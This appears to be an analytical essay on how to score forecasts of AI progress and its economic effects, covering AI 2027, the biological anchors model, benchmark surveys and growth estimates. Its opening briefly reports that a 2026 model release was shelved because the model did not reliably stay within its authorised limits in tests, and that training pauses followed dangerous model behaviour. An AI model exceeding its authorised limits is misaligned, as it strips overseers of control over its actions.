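The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Several decisions by AI developers that year bear on whether this condition held. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and had held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported a further pause in training at OpenAI in late September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

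Read literally, the condition wasn't met, so later outcomes can't test the forecasts. But it arguably wouldn't have been met in any year, since companies always spend some time on testing that they could have skipped. Nobody can measure how fast progress would have been at the technical limit either. Forecasters could therefore use the condition to excuse any late arrival.

The effect of a pause depends on its length. Forecaster A, who gives transformative AI a 12.9% chance of arriving each year, would expect a complete two-week halt to delay about half a percentage point of probability. That is too little to justify cancelling A's forecast, though an open-ended halt could justify it. A better condition would set a limit in advance, for example that no leading company stops training its most capable models for more than three months in total.

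Some forecasts can still be scored if the condition fails. The period before the failure counts as usual, so the scorer can end the scoring period there and use the survival score for pending forecasts. Forecasts of what existing models can do remain valid, as do forecasts of how much ability a given amount of computing power produces, which resemble forecasts of warming per unit of forcing. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would affect a question about public releases, but not one about whether the company had built such a model.

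Stopping the clock introduces a bias if companies pause because the event is close. Suppose forecaster A is right, but companies always halt work when tests show that transformative AI is within a few months. A then receives a log score penalty of 0.14 for each year without the event and never gets credit for a hit. Forecaster B, who gives 2.7% a year, is penalised only 0.03 a year and keeps the better score. Survival scores are fair only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how near the event is. The 2026 pauses clearly don't meet this condition, because they followed dangerous behaviour by the most advanced models.

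Showing that forecasts caused any of this is harder. The connection is fairly direct for COVID-19, since Howerton and colleagues report that two rounds of projections informed the decision to recommend new boosters for a wide range of ages in September 2022. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses followed security incidents, so they are weak evidence that forecasts changed policy, though earlier warnings may have made the companies quicker to respond. The evidence that forecasts affect investment is no clearer. If spending rises after a bold forecast, the forecaster and the investors may both have been responding to the same technical progress. Stronger evidence would be board papers that cite the forecast, or a difference in spending between companies that took it seriously and similar ones that didn't.

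### When a forecaster says the warning worked

If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can claim that the warning prevented it. The claim is sometimes true, so a scorer can't simply reject it. Suppose that a real danger has a 40% chance of causing a disaster without precautions and a 5% chance with them. Suppose also that if the warning was unfounded, the chance was 1% with or without precautions.

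| | Chance of no disaster if the danger was real | Chance of no disaster if the warning was empty | Evidence from no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions taken | 95% | 99% | 1.04 to 1 for "empty" |
| No precautions | 60% | 99% | 1.65 to 1 for "empty" |

If people took precautions against a forecast disaster, its absence is almost no evidence either way, so the forecast can't fairly be called a success or a false alarm. If nobody took precautions, its absence counts against the forecaster, who can't claim that the warning worked.

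To tell these cases apart, the forecaster has to name the precautions when issuing the warning, and give a date and the probabilities with and without them. A warning might give AI a 10% chance of causing a major power cut by 2030 if grid operators allow it to control their networks without human approval, and 2% if they don't. The scorer then only needs to find out what the operators did. Whether the warning persuaded them affects how useful it was, but not how accurate it was.

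Comparisons between places can help show whether the precautions mattered, as they did in Merton's example of the unions. If some countries required human approval and others didn't, and none had a major power cut, the warning looks exaggerated. But one such comparison is weak evidence when the probability is 10%, and the countries that chose precautions may already have had weaker grids. A global catastrophe would leave no unaffected country to compare.

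Scorers have to apply the same corrections to successes. If a forecaster may attribute a miss to a pause, then a hit that came only because governments unexpectedly spent heavily on AI also needs adjusting, just as the 1970 climate projections lost skill once Hausfather and colleagues corrected their forcing. The scorer should also publish how many forecasts are void because their conditions failed. If 18 of a forecaster's 20 warnings are void, only two count toward the forecaster's track record.

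## Judging forecasts of AI capabilities

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI progress up to the end of 2027. In the story, AI takes over programming early in 2027, then AI research, and by the end of the year it is far more capable than people. Many of the predictions have numbers and dates, so readers could start checking them within months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They had helped write the story, so they were grading their own work, but they published a spreadsheet of all the quantitative predictions and outcomes. They expressed the results as a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, an AI company in the story reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI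 was worth $300 billion when the story came out and $500 billion in October. The rise took six months instead of the predicted two, so by a rough calculation the pace was one third.

Overall, they put the pace at about 65%, and in July 2026 they said newer data suggested "more like 75%". Individual results varied widely. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix faults in real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story.

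The pace for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which version of the *AI 2027* forecast is used. This horizon works like the 50% horizon but requires an AI system to succeed 80% of the time, so it is shorter. The pace was 1.04 compared with a central run of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, but 0.66 compared with the curve in the published graph, which contained an error. The published curve is the fairer test of the forecast readers saw, and the central run is the better test of the forecasting model.

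The overall figure also depends on how the scorer groups the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%. They reason that most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power can achieve, so computing power shouldn't dominate the grade. That is sensible, but a scorer should choose the weights before seeing the results.

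The choice moves the implied dates by more than a year. The events forecast for 2027 come 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those months by the pace and counting from publication gives the new dates.

| Pace | Events of 2027 begin | Events of 2027 end |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

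Lifland and Kokotajlo got the same dates for progress at 65% of the forecast pace, then moved them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Stretching the timeline this way assumes that a delay in 2025 predicts a similar delay in 2027, but the later events depend on AI speeding up research, which had barely begun in 2025.

A pace isn't a proper score either, because the story gives no probabilities for most events. The authors also judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace, including one that coding AIs would work more like employees. There was no written rule for deciding what would count as working like an employee.

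### Forecasts for a single year

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the 421 responses. The last column below gives the median forecast's skill relative to a forecast of "no change", using squared errors.

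| Test | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | over 0.99 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.40 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.82 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.93 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | over 0.99 |

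These are good forecasts, although "no change" is an easy baseline to beat when scores are rising quickly. The skill also depends on the starting score. The survey first listed 55% for SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's o3 model then raised the best score to 71.7%. Starting from 55% would increase the skill from 0.40 to 0.92 for the same forecast. The RE-Bench outcome is also less certain than it looks because it covers only five of the seven problems.

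The median hides some careless answers. Some people forecast more than 1.82 on RE-Bench, which is roughly the highest score anyone could get.

Forecasters did worse at predicting dangerous abilities. In the survey, they estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas. The question on persuasion became void when OpenAI dropped that category. For the other three, the median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three levels, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related decisions by one company are very little evidence, and forecasters had to predict the company's willingness to report a danger as well as the danger itself.

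The respondents were mostly followers of the AI Digest, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half forecast the test results about as well as those who expected this to happen later. A person can expect rapid progress on tests and still expect automation to take decades, so the accuracy of these forecasts couldn't show which group was right about 2030.

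Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, came third in the survey. Her rank is evidence of her skill at one-year AI forecasts, but it doesn't test the model.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of their answers with events up to October 2026. Todd is on the panel and graded his own forecasts along with the others.

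Most of the panel expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3 hours at the end of 2026, but a model reached that in April. Todd had forecast 6 hours. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the same date, and the best score reached 94% in September.

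According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters' underestimate of progress on the mathematical olympiad fits this pattern, but these results are not independent of each other.

Todd attributes his errors mainly to choosing the wrong trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. After two years, a one-hour horizon would reach 9 hours at the old rate and 100 hours at the new one. "The trend continues" is therefore a usable baseline only if the scorer says when the trend began. The post includes a forecast that growth would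 slow in 2026 or 2027, so extending the faster trend was not the only reasonable choice.

The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. The median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the seven, but experts may need years to validate it. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports a later proof of another, the Riemann Hypothesis, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

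If mathematicians accept that AI solved such a problem in 2026, the survey's median forecast will score badly. A median wait of 30 years with a constant hazard gives a 4.5% chance in the first two years. The log score for an event in the second year is 3.8, compared with 2.2 for forecaster A, whose median is 5 years. That favours A by 5 to 1. These figures depend on assuming a constant hazard, because a median alone doesn't show how much probability the researchers gave to early dates.

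Other self-graded records show how much the rules for "partly right" can matter. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if they count as half.

*situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It lists three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The essay scores three out of four if "on track" counts as success, but zero out of one if only final results count. The post states what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the standard later.

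### The biological anchors model

Cotra's 2020 model forecasts the arrival of transformative AI by estimating, in four steps, when someone could afford enough computation to train it.

1. Estimate how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020, by comparison with biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed perhaps 10⁴¹. Cotra used six such comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight.
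2. Reduce the requirement each year as researchers find more efficient methods.
3. Estimate how much computation the largest project could buy each year, given falling hardware prices and rising budgets.
4. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that the project could afford.

The result was a median of about 2050, but that date depends largely on the weights given to the anchors, which are a matter of judgment. Suppose that better methods and cheaper hardware each halve the cost of computation every 2.5 years, and that spending doubles every two years. Affordable computation, measured in 2020 terms, then grows tenfold about every 2.6 years. At that rate, going from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations takes 43 years.

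In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had adopted a lower bar, AI that could automate AI research. Some of the ten-year change therefore came from redefining the target event, and a scorer shouldn't treat all of it as a correction.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* forecasts when AI will be able to do the work of a company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply. It has two versions. One extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches a length that the modellers think would be enough for that work. The other forecasts when AI will reach a very high score on RE-Bench, then adds the estimated time needed to close the gaps between that test and real programming. Both allow for AI speeding up its own development.

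The shape of the horizon's growth is an important choice. If the horizon doubles every five months, 11 doublings take 55 months and turn one hour into about 2,000, or one working year. In the model's alternative "superexponential" case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

Eleven doublings take 34 months and infinitely many take 50, so if this case is right, even a requirement of a million years would be met within 50 months. Lifland originally gave this case a probability of 45%.

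In a long 2025 critique, the blogger titotal argued that the superexponential curve had little support in data, that its exact form was arbitrary, and that the modellers had overridden their own statistical fit for RE-Bench with a personal forecast. Titotal also pointed out that the graph they had publicised didn't look like a typical run of their model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with titotal about the graph, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. By then an updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of 2027 or earlier. They defended superexponential growth by arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also defended using personal judgment, because no data existed for several important steps, and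 called the model the least bad one available. Lifland accepted that the number of free choices in the model was a reason to distrust it.

Later results settled one small part of the dispute. The modellers had rejected a curve that levelled off at 0.5 on RE-Bench because human experts' solutions scored 1. They were right to do so, since the best AI score had passed 1 by the end of 2025. But this is no evidence for superexponential growth, the assumption titotal mainly criticised.

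### Rerunning the model

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the timelines model with a larger one, which it reruns as data arrive. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because new AI models had stayed on the fast trend. He also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, a new model, had impressed him.

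Assuming simple exponential growth from a one-hour horizon, reaching three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one working year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. Of the 25 months' difference, about 19 come from the shorter doubling time, which METR's data support, and about 6 come from the lower target, which is based on an impression of one model.

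In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

Three months later, the model failed a test in an unexpected direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led Lifland to move his median to 2027. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

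Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. The team's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the fastest on the team. If the figure is right, a rival forecaster who expected it could lead by a likelihood ratio of more than 25 to 1. The model was too slow on this measure, although critics had mostly called the team's models too fast.

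The 1.7 is uncertain. One simple way to get it is to credit AI with 80% of the extra speed, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation turns that range into 1.24 to 2.6. An acceleration of 1.24 would have been much less surprising than one of 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that, apart from one jump, the acceleration is hard to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from fully checking METR's conclusion.

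Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7. In those runs, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make human researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. The date moved later when the runs also had to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. Filtering guarantees that the model agrees with recent events, so the agreement can't count as a success. It also leaves only unusual runs, in which the quantities the modellers had guessed took extreme values. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from about July 2027 to mid-2028, which suggests that the February date depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

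### Both models against the checklist

The five questions for large models apply to both.

| Question | Biological anchors | AI 2027 timelines model |
|---|---|---|
| Has someone tested each part separately? | Trends in cost, yes; the link from brains to training, no | The horizon trend, yes; the horizon needed for automation, no |
| Do the data come from before the event? | Yes, when people did the research | Yes, with a guessed allowance for help from AI |
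| How many free choices? | Weights for six anchors, plus several trends | Shape of growth, required horizon, remaining gaps, help from AI |
| How far do other choices move the answer? | Decades | Medians of 2027, 2028 and 2032 from three sets of forecasters in 2025 |
| Does it beat a simple rule at a similar horizon? | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

Each model combines measurable trends with a threshold that nobody can measure. Good data on computing costs or time horizons can improve the trend estimates while leaving the forecast date almost as uncertain. The timelines model has the advantage that events can quickly prove its shorter-range forecasts wrong, as they did in November. The biological anchors model spreads its probability across such a wide range of dates that even several more years without transformative AI would be only weak evidence against it.

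### Whether benchmark scores are evidence of automation

Karnofsky compares forecasting transformative AI to watching water heat up. Nothing bubbles at 150° Fahrenheit, but someone who knows that water boils at 212° can predict that it will boil. Benchmarks are useful in the same way if they measure the right quantity and forecasters know roughly what level of it would make AI transformative.

One argument for relying on time-horizon trends is that time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and people who expected the growth to slow have mostly been wrong. The belief that AI would still struggle with hard mathematics in 2026 is no longer a reason to expect late automation. Evidence from inside AI companies also supports the trends. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without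 AI.

This evidence still depends partly on benchmarks, because METR measured the acceleration with an index of test scores. Self-reports are also unreliable. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. An Anthropic co-founder, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

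One objection to judging capability forecasts by test scores is that the scores can misrepresent progress. Once models solve nearly every problem in a test, as on FrontierMath, scores have little room to rise, even if the models keep improving. Test problems are also tidier than real work. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks give clear feedback and seldom run in parallel, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Karnofsky adds that AI doesn't develop abilities in the order people do, since computers beat the best chess players long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats.

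In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares test results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

If real-world horizons grow as quickly as those on tests, a large gap between the two only delays automation. A 40-fold gap is 5.3 doublings, or a delay of 21 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam's more important claim is that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly than the tests implied. If that continues, forecasts based on tests will be wrong by many years. But five months is a short record, and staff may give AI harder or vaguer tasks as it improves, which would keep the success rate down even while ability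 rose.

High test scores are probably necessary for automated research but far from sufficient. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. She expects models to max out today's tests with 95% probability if automation is that close, and 60% if it isn't. When they do, her forecast should rise only to 15%. Falling short would have been stronger evidence, cutting her forecast to about 1%. Independent measurements of how often AI completes real research projects without help would be much more informative than another maxed-out test.

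### A scorecard

The fast forecast here is *AI 2027*, together with its authors' later updates.

| Forecast | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Scored: too fast |
| An AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | Scored: too fast |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue in 2025 | About $20 billion | Scored: slightly too slow |
| Coding AIs work more like employees in 2025 | No agreed measure | Unscorable |
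| 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026 | Far shorter when last measured | Pending |
| Automated coder by mid-2028 (50%), if AI progresses as fast as technically feasible | Companies paused some training in 2026 | Condition failed, read literally |
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Not yet | Pending |

Judges may be unable to score the last entry because nobody has defined a "substantial" slowdown. They may also disagree about AI's role in research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

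The slow forecast is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, using the answers that Todd reports.

| Forecast | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Scored: too slow |
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Passed in April | Pending, already too slow |
| Below 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Pending, already too slow |
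| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July | Pending, since revenue can fall |

None of the scored entries on either card concerns the automation of AI research. Both sources do forecast the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, which the panel put at 3 hours and *AI 2027* implied would be about 120. If the actual figure is 30 hours, the panel will be closer in hours (off by 27, against 90), but *AI 2027* will be closer in proportion (off by a factor of 4, against 10). Proportional error makes more sense for a quantity that grows by doubling, but the scorer should commit to it before METR publishes the figure.

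## Judging forecasts of AI's effects on the economy

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by a factor of several hundred. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 of them. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Antonin Bergeaud and colleagues made a similar calculation for the euro area. Economists at Goldman Sachs were more optimistic, and the highest figure comes from GATE, a computer model built at Epoch AI. The economist Tyler Cowen has separately guessed half a percentage point a year.

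| Forecast | What it measures | Where and when | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity | United States, over ten years | At most 0.07 points more a year |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Total factor productivity | Euro area, over ten years | 0.29 points more a year |
| Cowen | Economic growth | No fixed period | 0.5 points more a year |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Output per hour worked | United States, ten years after wide adoption | 1.5 points more a year |
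| GATE, default settings | Total output | World, by 2035 | 30% growth a year |

Some of the gap comes from the choice of measure. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it excludes growth that comes from building more factories or data centres. Output per hour includes that growth. One OECD forecast is 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points for total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 for output per hour. GATE's 30% is the world economy's total growth rate, although Cunningham's table lists it as an addition to growth. Subtracting the recent rate of about 3% leaves an addition of about 27 points.

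Most of the gap comes from assumptions, and Acemoglu's are easy to see because he multiplies a few numbers together. About 20% of American work tasks are exposed to AI, firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, each automated task saves 27% of its labour cost, and labour makes up about 57% of costs:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071.

That is 0.71% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. Doubling the first three numbers would multiply the result by eight, to 0.57 points a year, slightly more than Cowen's guess. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the research into a similar formula and got 0.68 points a year.

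Agreement between forecasts can also be misleading when one relies on another. The Bank for International Settlements projected that AI would make output almost 30% higher after ten years, but it assumed the 1.5-point productivity gain behind that figure, based partly on Goldman Sachs's forecast. An error in Goldman Sachs's forecast would therefore affect both.

### GATE and the people who built it

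Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links three sets of equations. The first converts spending on chips and research into computing power, the second converts computing power into the share of work tasks that AI can do, and the third converts automated tasks into output. Some of that output pays for more chips. An imaginary planner who knows how the whole system works chooses how much to invest to maximize people's consumption over time.

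GATE's default settings give economic growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped create the model, call this extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux* and say they designed GATE for qualitative insights. They were surprised by how early growth took off. It can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. They then added obstacles, including uncertain investors and workers who can't switch to other tasks, and growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

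In the default run, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Five of the largest American technology companies together spent about $448 billion on all their buildings and equipment that year, less than a fiftieth as much. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Either way, the default growth path depends on investment that didn't happen, so it is best treated as a conditional forecast whose condition failed. We would therefore learn little about the rest of the model from ordinary growth in 2027.

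Ege Erdil, the lead author, has said he doesn't personally expect 30% growth over the next ten years. In a podcast, he and Matthew Barnett, who also worked on GATE, discussed when growth would exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. If we take 12.5 years for Barnett and assume a constant hazard for both, the chances of this happening in the next ten years are as follows.

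| | Chance of growth above 5% within ten years | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, default settings | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Barnett | 43% | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Erdil | 18% | 0.67 | 0.03 |

A single score for all three would be meaningless. The authors can allow for what they know they left out of the model, but the model's output changes only when someone changes its equations or settings. Whether growth reached 30% or stayed at 3%, the result would count for or against the model's default run, not Erdil.

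Erdil also has a short forecasting record of his own. In 2023 he thought the leading AI companies might have revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion a year ten years later. OpenAI and Anthropic together had already reached the top of that range by July 2026. That is a reason to suspect that he expects AI to spread too slowly, but it has no bearing on GATE.

### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tried to separate views about AI from views about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. About one in 40 of the invited experts ended up in the sample. The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience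 and location.

Participants gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as they do them now. Economists on average gave these 39%, 47% and 14%. Participants then forecast the economy, both overall and for particular scenarios. These are the median forecasts of annual growth in American output:

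| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth averaged 2.4% from 2021 to 2025, so the overall forecasts are close to "no change". Economists gave reasons such as slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 58% by 2050, or to 55% with rapid AI.

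The forecasts for 2025–29 are a poor test of what rapid AI would do. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so most of the growth being forecast would come before AI reached that level. The forecasts for 2045–49 avoid this problem, but nobody can score them for more than twenty years. Most of the scenario forecasts will also go unscored, because only one scenario can hold.

Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree more about how much the economy would grow in a given AI scenario than about how good AI will become. Cunningham had argued the opposite. In the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, disagreement about the same scenario made up 16.1% of the total variation, and disagreement about AI's progress made up 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

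A rough calculation shows why the second figure is so small. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of between 6.7% and 20%. If rapid AI adds one percentage point to growth, moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises an overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points, while the middle half of the actual forecasts ran from 2% to 3%.

This result is limited because two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may be picturing different AI systems, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI. The researchers also capped growth at 10% in this analysis, although some AI experts had forecast much more, and the sample included few people who expect explosive economic growth.

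Published forecasts differ partly because they make different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks in ten years, while in GATE it can take over most tasks. But a large disagreement about economics would remain even if everyone expected the same AI. When economists were told to assume machines that outperform people at most tasks, their median forecast was growth of 3.3% to 3.5%. In GATE, growth exceeds 20% with machines that can do less than a third of tasks.

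### How long a gain takes to show

Suppose that annual growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of s points. The average of n years then has a standard error of s/√n, assuming the years are independent. For a gain of d points to equal two standard errors, the usual threshold for a clear result, we need

n = (2s/d)² years.

If s is 1.5, a gain of 0.5 points takes (3/0.5)², or 36, years to detect. The value of s depends on the measure and the period. A few pandemic years can change it a lot, so the table gives three values.

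| Gain in annual growth | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu) | 816 years | 1,837 years | 3,265 years |
| 0.29 points (Bergeaud and colleagues) | 48 years | 107 years | 190 years |
| 0.5 points (Cowen) | 16 years | 36 years | 64 years |
| 1.5 points (Goldman Sachs) | 2 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 27 points (GATE) | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

Within a decade, growth figures could confirm only the forecasts in the last two rows. A jump in growth could refute Acemoglu's forecast, but growth figures can never confirm it.

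Even these waits are too short. After 36 years, a true gain of 0.5 points has only an even chance of reaching the threshold, because luck is as likely to lower the measured gain as to raise it. The calculation also assumes that we know what growth would have been without AI, but we have to estimate that from past growth, which adds more error.

According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), US output per hour outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. This rise of 0.7 points is larger than Cowen's guess, but if s is 1.5, the standard error of the rise is also about 0.7, so chance could easily explain it. The faster growth also began three years before ChatGPT appeared. With only 12 years of baseline data, a gain of 0.5 points could never reach two standard errors, however long we waited, because the baseline's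 own standard error is 0.43 points.

Revisions to the data are another source of error. In November 2026 the government raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change ten times the size of the annual gain Acemoglu predicted.

### Scoring the steps in between

AI can raise output only if firms adopt it, it makes work more productive, and someone pays for the computers. Evidence about each of these conditions appears sooner than evidence from total output. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) also argues that the assumptions that make forecasts differ already lead to testable predictions.

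AI adoption is growing quickly, but its measured level depends on the wording of the survey. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The figure was about 10% by late 2025. It then jumped to about 18%, mainly because the bureau began asking about use in any part of the business. A scorer who joined the two series would therefore overstate the growth in adoption.

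AI use, as measured by the new question, has continued to rise. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% of those with 20 to 49 used AI, according to data published on 22 October 2026. A year earlier, a widely shared chart had seemed to show adoption slowing among large companies.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. The adoption rate is evidence against any forecast that firms would ignore AI. It doesn't refute Acemoglu's forecast, which depends on the share of tasks that firms automate, because a firm counts as a user whether AI does 1% of its work or half.

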